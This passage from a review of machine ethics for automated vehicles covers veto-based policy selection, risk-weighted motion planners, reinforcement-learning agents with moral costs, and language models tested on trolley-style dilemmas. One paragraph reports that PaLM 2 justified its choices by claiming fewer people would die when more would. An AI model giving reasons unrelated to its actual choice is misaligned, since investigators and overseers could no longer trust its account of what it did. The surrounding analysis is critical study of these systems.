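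The basic rule can allow options that hardly anyone supports, because opponents who share no common ranking cannot combine their vetoes. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a version that calculates veto power by dividing the size of the opposing group by the number of people who approve of the option. If 30 people oppose an option and 70 approve of it, the opponents' veto power is $30/70$, about 43%, instead of 30%. As opposition approaches half, this power approaches 100%, so an option needs the approval of at least half the voters to pass.

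Both versions of the rule were tested on 60 sets, each containing 100 possible policies for automated vehicles, with models of 137 countries as the voters. In all 60 sets, the basic rule allowed at least one policy that lacked majority approval, while the revised rule never did. Every set contained at least one policy that all 137 models approved.

That unanimity is less reassuring than it sounds. Moral Machine users never said which policies they would accept, so the researchers had to derive approvals from the fitted weights, for instance by counting a country's highest-scoring policies as acceptable. A survey for this purpose would have to ask people directly which policies they would reject. Treating countries as voters also hides minorities that exist in all of them. If cyclists are outnumbered in every country, averaging may remove their objections from all 137 national votes, leaving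 no country to veto a policy they oppose.

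## Simulation tests of planners with ethical costs

A regulator who had decided how heavily to weigh each person's harm and which crash policies to forbid would still need software to apply those decisions in traffic. In an automated vehicle, that software is the motion planner, which determines where the vehicle will be over the next few seconds. Since 2020, several research groups have written moral formulas into motion planners and run them in simulated traffic.

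### Where ethics enters a motion planner

A typical planner repeatedly generates candidate paths, each with a position and speed for every moment, and predicts where other road users will go in the same period. It scores each path with a cost function and passes the one with the lowest score to the steering and brakes. The vehicle follows only the start of that path before a new plan replaces it.

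An ordinary cost function covers progress, comfort and distance from obstacles. Engineers can add a moral rule as a filter, which discards some paths before scoring, or as an extra term in the score. The planner's estimates matter as much as the rule. If a planner minimises total harm but its injury model understates the harm to cyclists by half, it behaves exactly as if it were programmed to count harm to cyclists at half weight.

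### The five-principle planner

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich combined a filter with four moral terms in the planner described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. For each path, the planner estimates every road user's risk as $p\times H$, where $p$ is the probability of a collision and $H$ is the harm it would cause.

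The probability comes from a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path and surrounds it with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions. The planner calculates how much of that spread overlaps the space the car would occupy.

For the harm, the planner first estimates how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed. For a road user $A$ struck by $B$, the change is

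$$\Delta v_A=\lvert\vec v_A-\vec v_B\rvert\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

where $m$ is mass and $\lvert\vec v_A-\vec v_B\rvert$ is the speed of one relative to the other, which depends on their directions as well as their speeds. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. A second formula turns this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

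$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The Munich team fitted the coefficients $c$ to American crash reports, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They matched the scale to the probability of a serious to fatal injury, graded 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. They left out age, gender and property damage.

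The planner uses the highest value of $p\times H$ along the path rather than the sum, because the chances of hitting the same cyclist at one moment and a tenth of a second later are not independent, and adding them would count one danger many times. However, this means that a car that stays beside a cyclist for five seconds scores no worse than one that passes in a second, if the peak risk is the same.

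The five principles use these estimates as follows, where $n$ is the number of road users and $R_i$ is the risk to road user $i$:

| Principle | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Least overall risk | $J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$ | Lowers the average risk |
| Equal treatment | $J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert$ | Lowers the average difference between two people's risks |
| Priority for the worst-off | $J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$ | Lowers the worst possible harm, whatever its probability |
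| Responsibility | $J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$ | Discounts the risk to people who caused the danger |
| Maximum acceptable risk | $R_i\le R_{\max}$ | Rejects paths that put anyone above the limit |

The planner combines the first four into one risk cost:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

In normal driving, the planner also adds costs for discomfort and slow progress. These costs have their own weights, which help determine how much danger to others a faster journey can justify.

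### What the weights do

Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence, because the terms for overall risk and equal treatment contain probabilities, which are usually tiny, and the term for the worst-off does not. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, is meant to correct for this by shrinking harm values that are less than 1.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a car can take a path with a 1% chance of a collision causing a pedestrian a harm of 0.9, or a path with a 20% chance of a collision causing its passenger a harm of 0.3. The pedestrian's risk would be 0.009 and the passenger's 0.06. Both the average risk and the difference in risk are lower on the first path. But if all the weights are 1 and $\gamma$ is 1, the first path costs about 0.91 and the second 0.39, so the car takes the second path and endangers its passenger. The planner changes its choice only when $\gamma$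 exceeds about 24. This seemingly technical exponent therefore determines whether a remote chance of grave harm outweighs a substantial chance of moderate harm.

The responsibility term has a different problem. Its value $r_i$ runs from 0 to just below 1, and the planner's designers describe three grounds for raising it:

- The road user is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates everywhere that a road user could physically and legally go, and a collision outside that area counts against them.
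- The road user drives a motor vehicle. Drivers carry a small share of responsibility at all times, which rises with the mass of the vehicle.
- The road user had more scope to avoid the collision, as the following driver does in a rear-end crash.

The responsibility term is intended to reduce concern for a responsible person without ever making it worthwhile to endanger them. In the 2022 preprint, however, the formula for overall risk divides by the number of road users, $n$, and the formula for responsibility does not. Subtracting the responsibility term from the overall risk leaves each person's risk multiplied by $1/n-r_i$, where $r_i$ is that person's responsibility. With four road users and a pedestrian whose responsibility is 0.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so these two terms together reward the planner for raising the pedestrian's risk. With 20 road users, a responsibility of 0.06 is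 enough to make the multiplier negative.

This is probably a slip in the printed formula, since dividing both terms by $n$ gives the multiplier $(1-r_i)/n$, which is always positive. As printed, the formula reverses the principle it was meant to express. Even a correct formula would need facts the car does not have. The Munich team cite the philosopher Antti Kauppinen on how complex responsibility can be, and note that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker.

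### When no path meets the risk limit

A planner that accepted no risk would never move the car, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The Munich planner accepts risks up to $R_{\max}$. This limit can affect ordinary manoeuvres, such as when the car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would put someone's risk above the limit. For the car's own passengers, the planner combines the risks from separate collisions before comparing them with the limit, so a risk of 0.03 from a truck and one of 0.02 from another car make about 0.049. It does not do this for other people because it has too little information about the other dangers they face.

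The planner sorts the candidate paths into four levels: valid paths, paths that exceed the risk limit, paths that lead to a collision, and paths that the car cannot physically follow. It chooses only from the best level that contains a path. In the earlier three-manoeuvre example, every option would exceed a limit of 0.25 per person, so the planner would move down a level, where it ignores comfort and progress and picks the path with the lowest risk cost.

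This procedure always produces a decision, so it passes the test of coverage. But once every path exceeds the limit, the limit has no effect. A path that exposes someone to a risk of 0.26 is then at the same level as one that exposes them to 0.90, and only the four weighted terms decide between them. A public promise that no car will impose more than a certain risk would therefore not hold in the accidents that worry people most.

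The designers do not propose final values for the weights or for $R_{\max}$. They want road users to settle these values by social consensus, and suggest that countries or even individuals might choose differently. Krügel and Uhl's experiments provide some evidence for such a choice, since participants mostly favoured the smallest sum of expected harms. But nobody has asked the public to choose $\gamma$, and few people could say what they thought about it.

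### The test in 2,000 scenarios

The Munich team compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection. Some scenarios reproduce recorded traffic from the United States, Europe and China, and others are dangerous situations that researchers constructed by hand. A "selfish" planner minimised the risk to its own car, and a "standard" planner ignored risk. The ethical planner weighted its principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users follow fixed courses and do not react to the car.

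Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the team compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users:

- Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner.
- The car's own passengers faced similar risks under the ethical and selfish planners.
- Other road users faced much lower risks under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, and pedestrians and cyclists gained most.
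- Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than people in vehicles, because a collision injures them more severely.

In these simulations, protecting people outside the car only slightly raised its passengers' risk, which was already small. People in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues were reluctant to buy a car that might sacrifice them, but buyers may object much less to a slight increase in risk than they did to imagining their own deaths.

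The comparison of risks is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The ethical planner was designed to reduce other people's risk, unlike the selfish one, and the risk model that guided both planners was also used to measure the result, so a difference in the intended direction mainly shows that the optimisation works. The harm in simulated crashes is a better measure because it depends on what happened in the simulation. It broadly followed the same pattern, except that the total harm to road users outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* attributes this discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the ethical planner's clearest benefit is still a reduction in predicted risk.

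The comparison also does not show which principle produced the result, because the ethical planner applied them all together. A planner that minimised only the sum of everyone's risks might have protected pedestrians and cyclists just as well, and there would have been fewer weights to justify.

### Three policies in one emergency

The Munich planner applies its moral terms all the time, whereas the planner that de Moura and colleagues tested in 2020 uses no ethical rule until every available action leads to a collision. It then chooses an action using a Rawlsian, utilitarian or egalitarian policy. The simulated vehicle hit a pedestrian under all three policies.

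A planner that doesn't look far enough ahead can create unavoidable accidents. The simulated car chose among 15 combinations of acceleration and steering and looked two seconds ahead. In one run without an ethical policy, two pedestrians stepped out while another vehicle approached from 80 metres away. The car swerved around the pedestrians before it could predict how the manoeuvre would end, became trapped, and hit a wall beyond the pavement. With one more planning step, it found a safe path, but the calculation took 802 seconds instead of 60. A moral rule applied at the moment of the crash would have treated this accident as unavoidable, although planning further ahead avoided it.

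The other lesson concerns the harm estimates. The car was in the same position when each policy took over, yet the expected harm from the same first action (braking slightly and steering hard) differed between policies:

| Policy | Automated car | First pedestrian | Oncoming vehicle | Second pedestrian | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | 3.64 | 0 | 6.94 | 0 | 10.58 |
| Utilitarian | 0.36 | 3.90 | 0.69 | 0 | 4.96 |
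| Egalitarian | 3.77 | 3.34 | 7.20 | 0 | 14.31 |

The likely reason is that the planner counts the harm from later collisions when it evaluates earlier decisions, and each policy would choose a different collision later. For a single choice between manoeuvres, designers can estimate the harms before they debate the moral rule, but in a series of choices the estimates depend on the rule the vehicle will follow next. Anyone who audits such a planner therefore has to examine the rule and the estimates together.

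### Supervising a planner with reasons

Another approach leaves the planner's cost function unchanged and monitors the result. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that an automated system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the reasons of the people concerned. Its supervisor gives each stakeholder a score between 0 and 1 for how well the car's behaviour respects that person's reasons. If any score drops below 0.7, the car has to plan again.

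They tested it on an everyday conflict in which a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road and can overtake only by entering the opposite lane. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane. The cyclist wants it to keep at least 8 metres away, and tolerates closer following for five seconds in total. The driver tolerates ten seconds behind the cyclist. Beyond each limit, the score is designed to fall exponentially:

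$$\text{score}=e^{-0.2x}$$

where $x$ is the excess in metres or seconds.

Without the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist to the end of the route, which took 35 seconds, and the driver's score fell to zero. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then lowered the cost of entering the opposite lane, and the car overtook the cyclist and finished the route in 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped during the manoeuvre and recovered afterwards.

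The scores make the decision easy to explain, because an investigator can see whose reasons prompted the new plan. But they also treat a second of extra waiting for the driver as equivalent to a metre of unwelcome closeness for the cyclist, and nobody argued for that equivalence. A score reaches 0.7 and triggers a new plan when $x$ is about 1.8, whether $x$ is measured in seconds for the driver or metres for the cyclist. In the test, the driver's impatience led to a manoeuvre that brought the car closer to the cyclist. A designer could set separate thresholds for safety and convenience, but would then have to decide how much more safety matters.

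The method is of little use in an unavoidable accident. Every path would leave somebody's score very low, so the supervisor would keep rejecting plans without ranking them. Suryana and colleagues say that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between values, and they leave the choice between alternative plans to future work. They also simulated only one road, so the test cannot show how the supervisor would perform in heavy oncoming traffic, when overtaking is dangerous and waiting is the right decision.

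### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the Munich planner for estimating every risk from the car's own point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may have measured a safe gap, but the other driver doesn't know this and may brake or swerve in surprise. Their planner therefore estimates two risks for each encounter. The first depends on the car's uncertainty about the other road user's movements, and the second on that road user's likely uncertainty about the car's.

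Researchers ran the planner in 683 CommonRoad scenarios with three settings. The egoistic setting counted only the risk to the car, the altruistic setting counted only the risk to other road users, and the collective setting averaged the two. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one lowered the risk cost for other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let it pass. Both cars covered an average of about 52 metres in the T-junction scenarios, so the collective setting caused little delay. The altruistic setting performed worst because it put the car at considerable risk without consistently lowering the risk to others much further.

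These percentages support the Munich result that a car can reduce the danger to others with only a modest disadvantage to itself. They have similar limits. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so it could not cause a crash by surprising them, and the improvement is again in a quantity that the planner calculates. Most of the scenarios (547 of 683) were variations on the T-junction.

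### How estimation errors change the choice

No good model exists of how well other road users can predict an automated car, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set this uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. In one merging scenario, the moral objective, road and traffic stayed the same, but the manoeuvre depended on the uncertainty setting. The car accelerated into a narrow gap at the low setting, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back at the moderate and high settings.

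The Munich planner's prediction network, WaleNet (Watch-and-Learn-Net), is a greater concern. Tolksdorf and colleagues used it and found that it often predicted physically impossible motion and was overconfident about the first moments of a path. When a prediction implied too much acceleration, they replaced it with one from a simpler model.

Overconfident predictions can greatly distort a risk estimate. Suppose a car's path passes two metres from where a pedestrian will probably be, and her sideways position follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is one metre, the chance that she is in the car's way is about 2.3%. If the network outputs half a metre instead, the chance falls to about 0.003%, some 700 times lower. No plausible moral weight could make up for an error that large. A cautious designer would widen the spread, but too wide a spread makes every path look dangerous and brings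 back the freezing robot problem.

In an unavoidable accident the injury model matters more, because some collision is nearly certain on every path and the choice depends on its severity. The harm curve is steep at intermediate speeds. With invented coefficients of $c_0=5$ and $c_1=0.3$, a speed change of 10 m/s gives a harm of 0.12, and 12 m/s gives 0.20. If the other path would cause someone a harm of 0.15, an error of 2 m/s reverses the decision. The model also gives nearly the same harm for a crash that is certain to break a leg badly and one that is certain to kill, because it measures the probability of at least a serious injury, which is high for both.

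Errors in perception can defeat the moral formula. The Munich planner allows for uncertainty about where other people will go but not for mistakes in detecting or locating them. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same harm model and three of the same cost terms to train a driving policy, and it also assumes reliable perception. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, her risk is absent from every term, so changing the weights cannot protect her. If they detect a pedestrian who isn't there, the car may endanger its passengers without protecting anyone. The priority for the worst-off is especially vulnerable to false alarms because it ignores probability and so treats a doubtful detection like a certain one.

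Random errors of this kind might partly cancel out across a fleet, but systematic ones do not. Crash data omit unreported collisions, and American data may not represent the vehicles and pedestrians of other countries. Regulators who want to know how a planner treats cyclists would therefore have to inspect its injury data as closely as its weights.

### From simulation to the road

When the planner's final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, TUM (2023) said that the software had so far been validated only in simulation and that it would be tested on the street in the research vehicle EDGAR. The later studies by Li and Okhrin, Suryana and colleagues, and Tolksdorf and colleagues also rely on simulation.

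A road test could check the planner's probabilities but not its behaviour in an unavoidable accident, since nobody would stage one with real people. EDGAR's software could record every occasion on which it estimated a 1% chance that a pedestrian would enter the car's path, and engineers could count how often pedestrians did. If the estimates are accurate, this should happen on about one in a hundred of those occasions, given enough recorded traffic. The test needs no collisions, and it would expose overconfident predictions like those Tolksdorf and colleagues found. Checking the injury model would require records of real crashes, including the speeds and angles of impact. Choosing the weights would remain a moral decision even if the probabilities and injury estimates both proved accurate.

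## Training experiments: moral objectives given to learning systems

A motion planner applies its formula to every path it evaluates, whereas a learning system develops a policy, a rule that links each situation directly to an action, by trial and error in a simulator. Training makes the actions that earn more points more likely. If engineers write the reward, they decide beforehand how many points each outcome earns or loses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a preference model trained on people's judgements assigns the points instead. A written reward fails when engineers leave something out or weigh it badly. A learned reward can fail because people judged badly or because the preference model predicts their judgements inaccurately, and the cause cannot be identified from the policy's behaviour alone.

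### One agent, several moral theories

Some early experiments used hand-written rewards in small simulated worlds. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built trolley problems on a grid, where the trolley advances one square at a time and the agent can walk to a switch or push a large man onto the track. They wrote a separate reward for each of two moral theories. The utilitarian reward subtracts a point for everyone harmed. The deontological reward subtracts nothing for harm the agent merely allows, and subtracts more for pushing the man than for diverting the trolley.

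The designer gives each theory a credence, but the two theories' rewards have no common scale, so Ecoffet and Lehman used voting to choose between actions. In Nash voting, a separate learner votes on behalf of each theory and has a fixed number of votes. When there was only one dilemma, each learner put all its votes on the action its theory favoured, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track.

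Nash voting also ignored compromises. In one problem, the agent could push one man, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. If ten people are on the main track, the rewards are:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is close to the best option under both theories, but Nash voting almost never chose it. Variance voting, the other method that Ecoffet and Lehman tested, did choose it. This method takes each theory's values, subtracts their average, divides by their standard deviation, and adds up the results weighted by the credence in each theory. If this were the only case the agent faced and the credences were equal, pushing would score −0.27, diverting 0.49 and doing nothing −0.21.

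Variance voting can go wrong when the agent gains an option that neither theory favours. Suppose five people are on the main track and one is on the side track, and the designer has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. At first, the rescaled gap between diverting and doing nothing is 2 under both theories, so diverting wins by 1.2 to 0.8 after weighting by credence. Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. This spreads out the utilitarian values far more, so rescaling shrinks the gap between the original options to 0.03 under utilitarianism but only to 0.22 under deontology. The agent then does nothing, and five people die instead of one.

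A car always has dreadful options, such as steering into a crowd. With this method, the dreadful options that designers included in training would affect how much each theory counted when the car chose between reasonable options.

### A limit on risk in recorded traffic

Li and Okhrin trained their agent on recorded traffic and kept its driving reward separate from its moral cost. The agent earns 25 points for reaching its destination. It loses 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, which is also the penalty for leaving the road. The moral cost combines the Munich planner's terms for overall risk, equal treatment and the worst-off. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$ whose expected total cost $D(\pi)$ stays within a limit $\eta$:

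$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\bigl[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(D(\pi)-\eta)\bigr]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the agent gives to risk relative to progress. Training raises $\lambda$ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it once the cost falls below. The designers choose the limit and don't have to choose the weight directly, but the weight that training finds depends on how dangerous the training traffic is. If most drives are quiet, the agent meets the limit easily and $\lambda$ falls towards zero.

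The limit also applies to an average over many drives, so it is weaker than a constraint on each action. If 99 drives have a value of 0 and one has a value of 50, the average is 0.5, which satisfies a limit of 0.6.

Li and Okhrin found that the cost was close to zero at most moments, with occasional spikes, so an agent that learns from a random sample of its experience rarely trains on dangerous moments. Their system stores past moments and more often replays those where the reward or the cost differed most from the agent's prediction. It shifts its emphasis towards whichever of the two the agent is predicting less accurately.

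Li and Okhrin trained the agents on 1,300 scenarios from six American cities, taken from a public dataset by the self-driving company Waymo, and tested them on 75 others. They compared the full system with versions that each lacked one part, and with a "selfish" version whose cost counted only the risk to the car itself. The table gives the average risks for each version, using a cost limit of 0.6 for those that had a limit.

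| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No moral cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Moral cost subtracted from the reward, no limit | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit, but no memory of earlier moments | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Limit, but no extra replay of surprising moments | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Full system, selfish cost | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Full system, moral cost | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Accounting for risk in any way made a large difference, and the full system did best. In one scenario, it stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the other agents tried to overtake. However, as in the Munich tests, the results were measured with the same risk model that guided the training.

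The finer comparisons are less secure. Li and Okhrin report that a tighter limit lowered the risk to others under both kinds of cost, but the selfish agent's risk to others rose from 0.119 at a limit of 1.0 to 0.157 at 0.75, then fell to 0.099 at 0.6. They also conclude that concern for others makes the car itself safer, yet at a limit of 1.0 the selfish agent faced a lower risk than the moral agent, 0.025 against 0.031. The same limit is probably stricter for the moral cost, which adds together three terms, than for the selfish cost, which has one. If a stricter limit makes an agent drive more cautiously, that agent would protect everyone better, whichever cost it uses.

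The test drives also covered everyday traffic, in which a careful agent can avoid harming anyone. They show that training with a moral cost can make a car keep its distance. Li and Okhrin did not test how the same policy would choose between two people it could not avoid.

### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* addressed that choice directly, using human comparisons. The paper introduces 200 scenarios in which braking cannot prevent a collision. A list of 40 numbers describes each scenario, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The agent can keep its course, swerve left or swerve right.

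A rulebook supplies two sets of correct answers, labelled "utilitarian" and "Kantian". The utilitarian answer is the manoeuvre that hits the fewest pedestrians, which means swerving left in 100 scenarios, keeping course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The Kantian answer is always to keep course.

Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied these theories, compared pairs of manoeuvres and chose the more ethically appropriate one. A Bradley–Terry model learned to predict their choices, and the agent's reward combined the model's score with a basic safety term:

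$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{safety}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}}$$

After two million training steps on human feedback, the agent that was meant to be utilitarian matched the rulebook in 42.5% of 40 test cases. When the researchers rewarded the agent directly instead, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They think human feedback lowered the score because the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to steering at someone, even when steering would have reduced casualties, and the agent learned this preference faithfully.

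### Why the agent never swerved left

The agent's choices do not fit that explanation well. It never swerved left across all 200 scenarios, but it did swerve right. Raters who disliked redirecting harm should have objected to swerves in both directions.

The test score of 42.5%, or 17 correct answers out of 40, also supports this. If the test cases had the same mix as the full set, 20 called for a left swerve, 12 for keeping course and 8 for a right swerve. An agent that never swerved left could then answer at most 20 correctly. This one answered 17 correctly, so at least five of those answers were right swerves. Apart from its failure to swerve left, it seems to have followed the casualty rule most of the time.

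Self-sacrifice is no better an explanation, because only pedestrians count under the rulebook. Steering into a wall to spare them is correct whatever happens to the passengers, so an agent that sacrificed its passengers for pedestrians would have scored well. This also makes "utilitarian" a poor name for the label, since a car with four passengers would have to drive off a cliff to avoid injuring one pedestrian.

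Other explanations are at least as plausible. Where people drive on the right, a left swerve often leads into oncoming traffic, and the raters may have disliked that. The agent may also have stopped swerving left early in training and so gathered little further evidence about left swerves. *The Ethical Decision Head* itself reports that the reward model overfit to noise in the comparisons, with the learned reward levelling off while the agent's results under the rulebook kept getting worse. This overfitting is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent faithfully learned what the raters preferred.

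The two figures are not directly comparable either. The 42.5% comes from a test on 40 cases, where chance could move the score by about 15 percentage points up or down. The 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve. No whole number of correct answers out of 40, 160 or 200 gives that percentage, so it may be an average over training runs rather than a score on the same test. The gap is so large that it is probably real, but its exact size is unreliable.

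A more serious problem is that dropping the human feedback also removed the preference model, so the comparison cannot show whether the result came from the raters' opinions or from a failure to learn them. The researchers could test this by replacing the raters with a program that follows the rulebook and training the agent in the same way. If the agent then swerved left when it should, the raters' opinions would be the likely cause of the original result. If it still did not, the fault would lie in the training. Swapping left and right in every scene would also show whether the agent had learned something about harm or only about direction. It would help to know how often the raters chose each manoeuvre, but the researchers do not report this.

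The researchers acknowledge that, with only two raters, even a clean result would describe two people's preferences. They also treat the Kantian agent as a check on the software rather than a moral result, which is right because an agent that ignored the scene completely would get every answer correct.

Raters in the experiment judged which manoeuvre was more ethically appropriate, not which one hit fewer people, so nothing in the task would make a reward learned from their judgements utilitarian. A regulator who wants cars to follow a particular rule can write it into the reward directly. Human comparisons are useful for finding out what people prefer, and in that case a difference between their preferences and the rulebook is not an error.

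### Language models on accident dilemmas

Large language models learn from text in which people discuss right and wrong, so they draw on far more human judgement than two raters can supply. Developers have begun to try them in driving software. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, rewrote the Moral Machine's dilemmas as text and had four models choose between the two outcomes. GPT-4's choices matched people's on most attributes but were more uncompromising, for instance in saving larger groups and people who obeyed the law.

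PaLM 2, a Google model, tended slightly to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it to justify such choices, it often answered that fewer people would die, when in fact more would. It gave the same reason when the groups were equal in size. An investigator who questioned a car's language model after a crash could therefore get a sensible reason unrelated to the choice.

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models and found that newer versions of a model are not reliably closer to human opinion. One update of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its effect for sparing pedestrians over passengers from −0.7 to 0.7, which means it went from sparing the pedestrians about 15% of the time to about 85%. People are close to evenly divided. A car that relied on such a model could change whom it protected after a routine software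 update.

The language of the question can also affect a model's choices. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on 460 dilemmas in each of 107 languages, presenting the two options in both orders. In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models closest to human preferences, always put humans before animals, but it gave animals more weight in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino. Models did not do systematically worse in languages with fewer speakers.

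Jin and colleagues also reworded the questions in five ways for two models. At least four of the five wordings produced the same answer in 75.9% of cases, so the wording substantially affected the answer in roughly a quarter. People also waver on hard cases, but an engineer has to choose one wording for the whole fleet, so every car would share any bias that wording introduced.

Across 75 models, Takemoto found that larger models came closer to the human averages, at a rate that implies a model must be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. After accounting for size and this kind of reasoning, Takemoto found no further improvement with later release dates, although 95% of the models dated from 2024 and 2025. Larger models and longer reasoning both require more computation, and bin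 Ahmad and Takemoto point out that a car has only milliseconds to decide. They suggest training a small, fast model to imitate a large one.

Some more recent work examines models' consistency instead of their agreement with people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test of whether models' choices between seven moral principles form a consistent ranking. Of the widely used models in the test, only GPT-5.2 came close, and not in every set of scenarios. The principles were general, not rules for driving. But a vehicle's objective has to be consistent, and a model whose choices form no ranking cannot supply one, even if its average answers are close to people's.

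### What matching the human average shows

A model that matches the human averages has learned a statistical pattern in people's opinions. Comparing a model's answers with those averages is still useful, because it quickly exposes models that should have no part in steering decisions. Two of the smaller Gemma 2 models, for instance, had an effect of −0.4 for group size, which means they saved the larger group only about 30% of the time.

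Close agreement with the human averages is much weaker evidence that a model would decide well, because the averages reflect how people divide. For example, a model matches the human figure of 0.49 for age by sparing the young about three times in four and the old once in four. If it always sided with the majority, its effect would be 1, which is slightly further from 0.49 than the 0 it would get by ignoring age. A strict preference for the young and complete neutrality therefore score almost equally badly on distance from the human figure.

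Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person, would match the averages best if a new person were drawn for every crash, but few people would want a fleet to work that way. Jin and colleagues rank GPT-4o Mini as the model furthest from human preferences largely because it nearly always gives the same answer to the same kind of dilemma. This consistency may be a fault in a chatbot meant to reflect the range of opinion, but it is an advantage in a vehicle if the rule behind its choices is good.

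The choice of human average also matters. Takemoto notes that the Moral Machine data come mostly from Western countries, and that nobody has established whether a smaller distance from the human average means better judgement in practice.

A model's answer to a dilemma may also differ from what it would do. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which concerns medical decisions, cites two studies in which models' stated moral positions did not match their decisions. This gap is harder to detect in driving, because a car makes a series of small decisions and each one changes what the car faces next.

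*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that studies of dilemmas offer limited guidance for autonomous driving. In its proposed system, a language model drives in simulation using historical cases and principles from Chinese philosophy. These are all written in ordinary language, and no numerical reward represents the values. This avoids choosing weights, but the model must decide how much each principle counts when two conflict, which is the decision regulators most need to inspect in an unavoidable accident.

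### Learning from invented cases

All these experiments have too few real cases to train on. A system can learn an ordinary driving skill, such as keeping to a lane, because every kilometre of driving provides examples. But recordings of traffic contain few dangerous moments, and far fewer in which every available manoeuvre would probably hurt someone. Even recorded crashes help little, because they may show drivers' reflexes rather than their judgement.

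Li and Okhrin replay rare events more often, which makes better use of the recorded examples. If a million recorded moments include a hundred dangerous ones, an agent that sees each of those fifty times as often will learn them thoroughly, but it will still have no experience of other kinds of danger. It may even learn accidental details, for example that most of the pedestrians came from the right.

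Researchers who want a system to learn choices between victims have to invent the cases, and those cases become part of the objective. In the Ethical Decision Head's scenarios, swerving left was the right answer half the time, so an agent that always swerved left would have scored 50%, more than the one trained on human feedback. In Ecoffet and Lehman's grids, the presence of a catastrophic option changed the agent's behaviour even though the agent never chose it. The Moral Machine's mix of dilemmas affects how strong each human preference appears to be, and so how close any language model comes to it.

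Researchers can reduce this influence by including each scene's mirror image, so that direction carries no information, and by varying the probability and severity of harm separately. They can also reserve whole types of accident for testing, because a random split puts near-copies of the training cases in the test set. For example, testing an agent on accidents involving motorcycles, when it has never trained on any, shows whether it has learned a principle. Cases written by a different group of authors would be an even harder test.

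Tests of this kind cannot show that the invented cases resemble the accidents a fleet will have. A written formula depends less on invented cases, because it can score a scene nobody imagined as long as the software can estimate the harms. Learning is better used to estimate those harms, because ordinary drives and crash records provide real evidence about them.

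## Law and vehicles on the road

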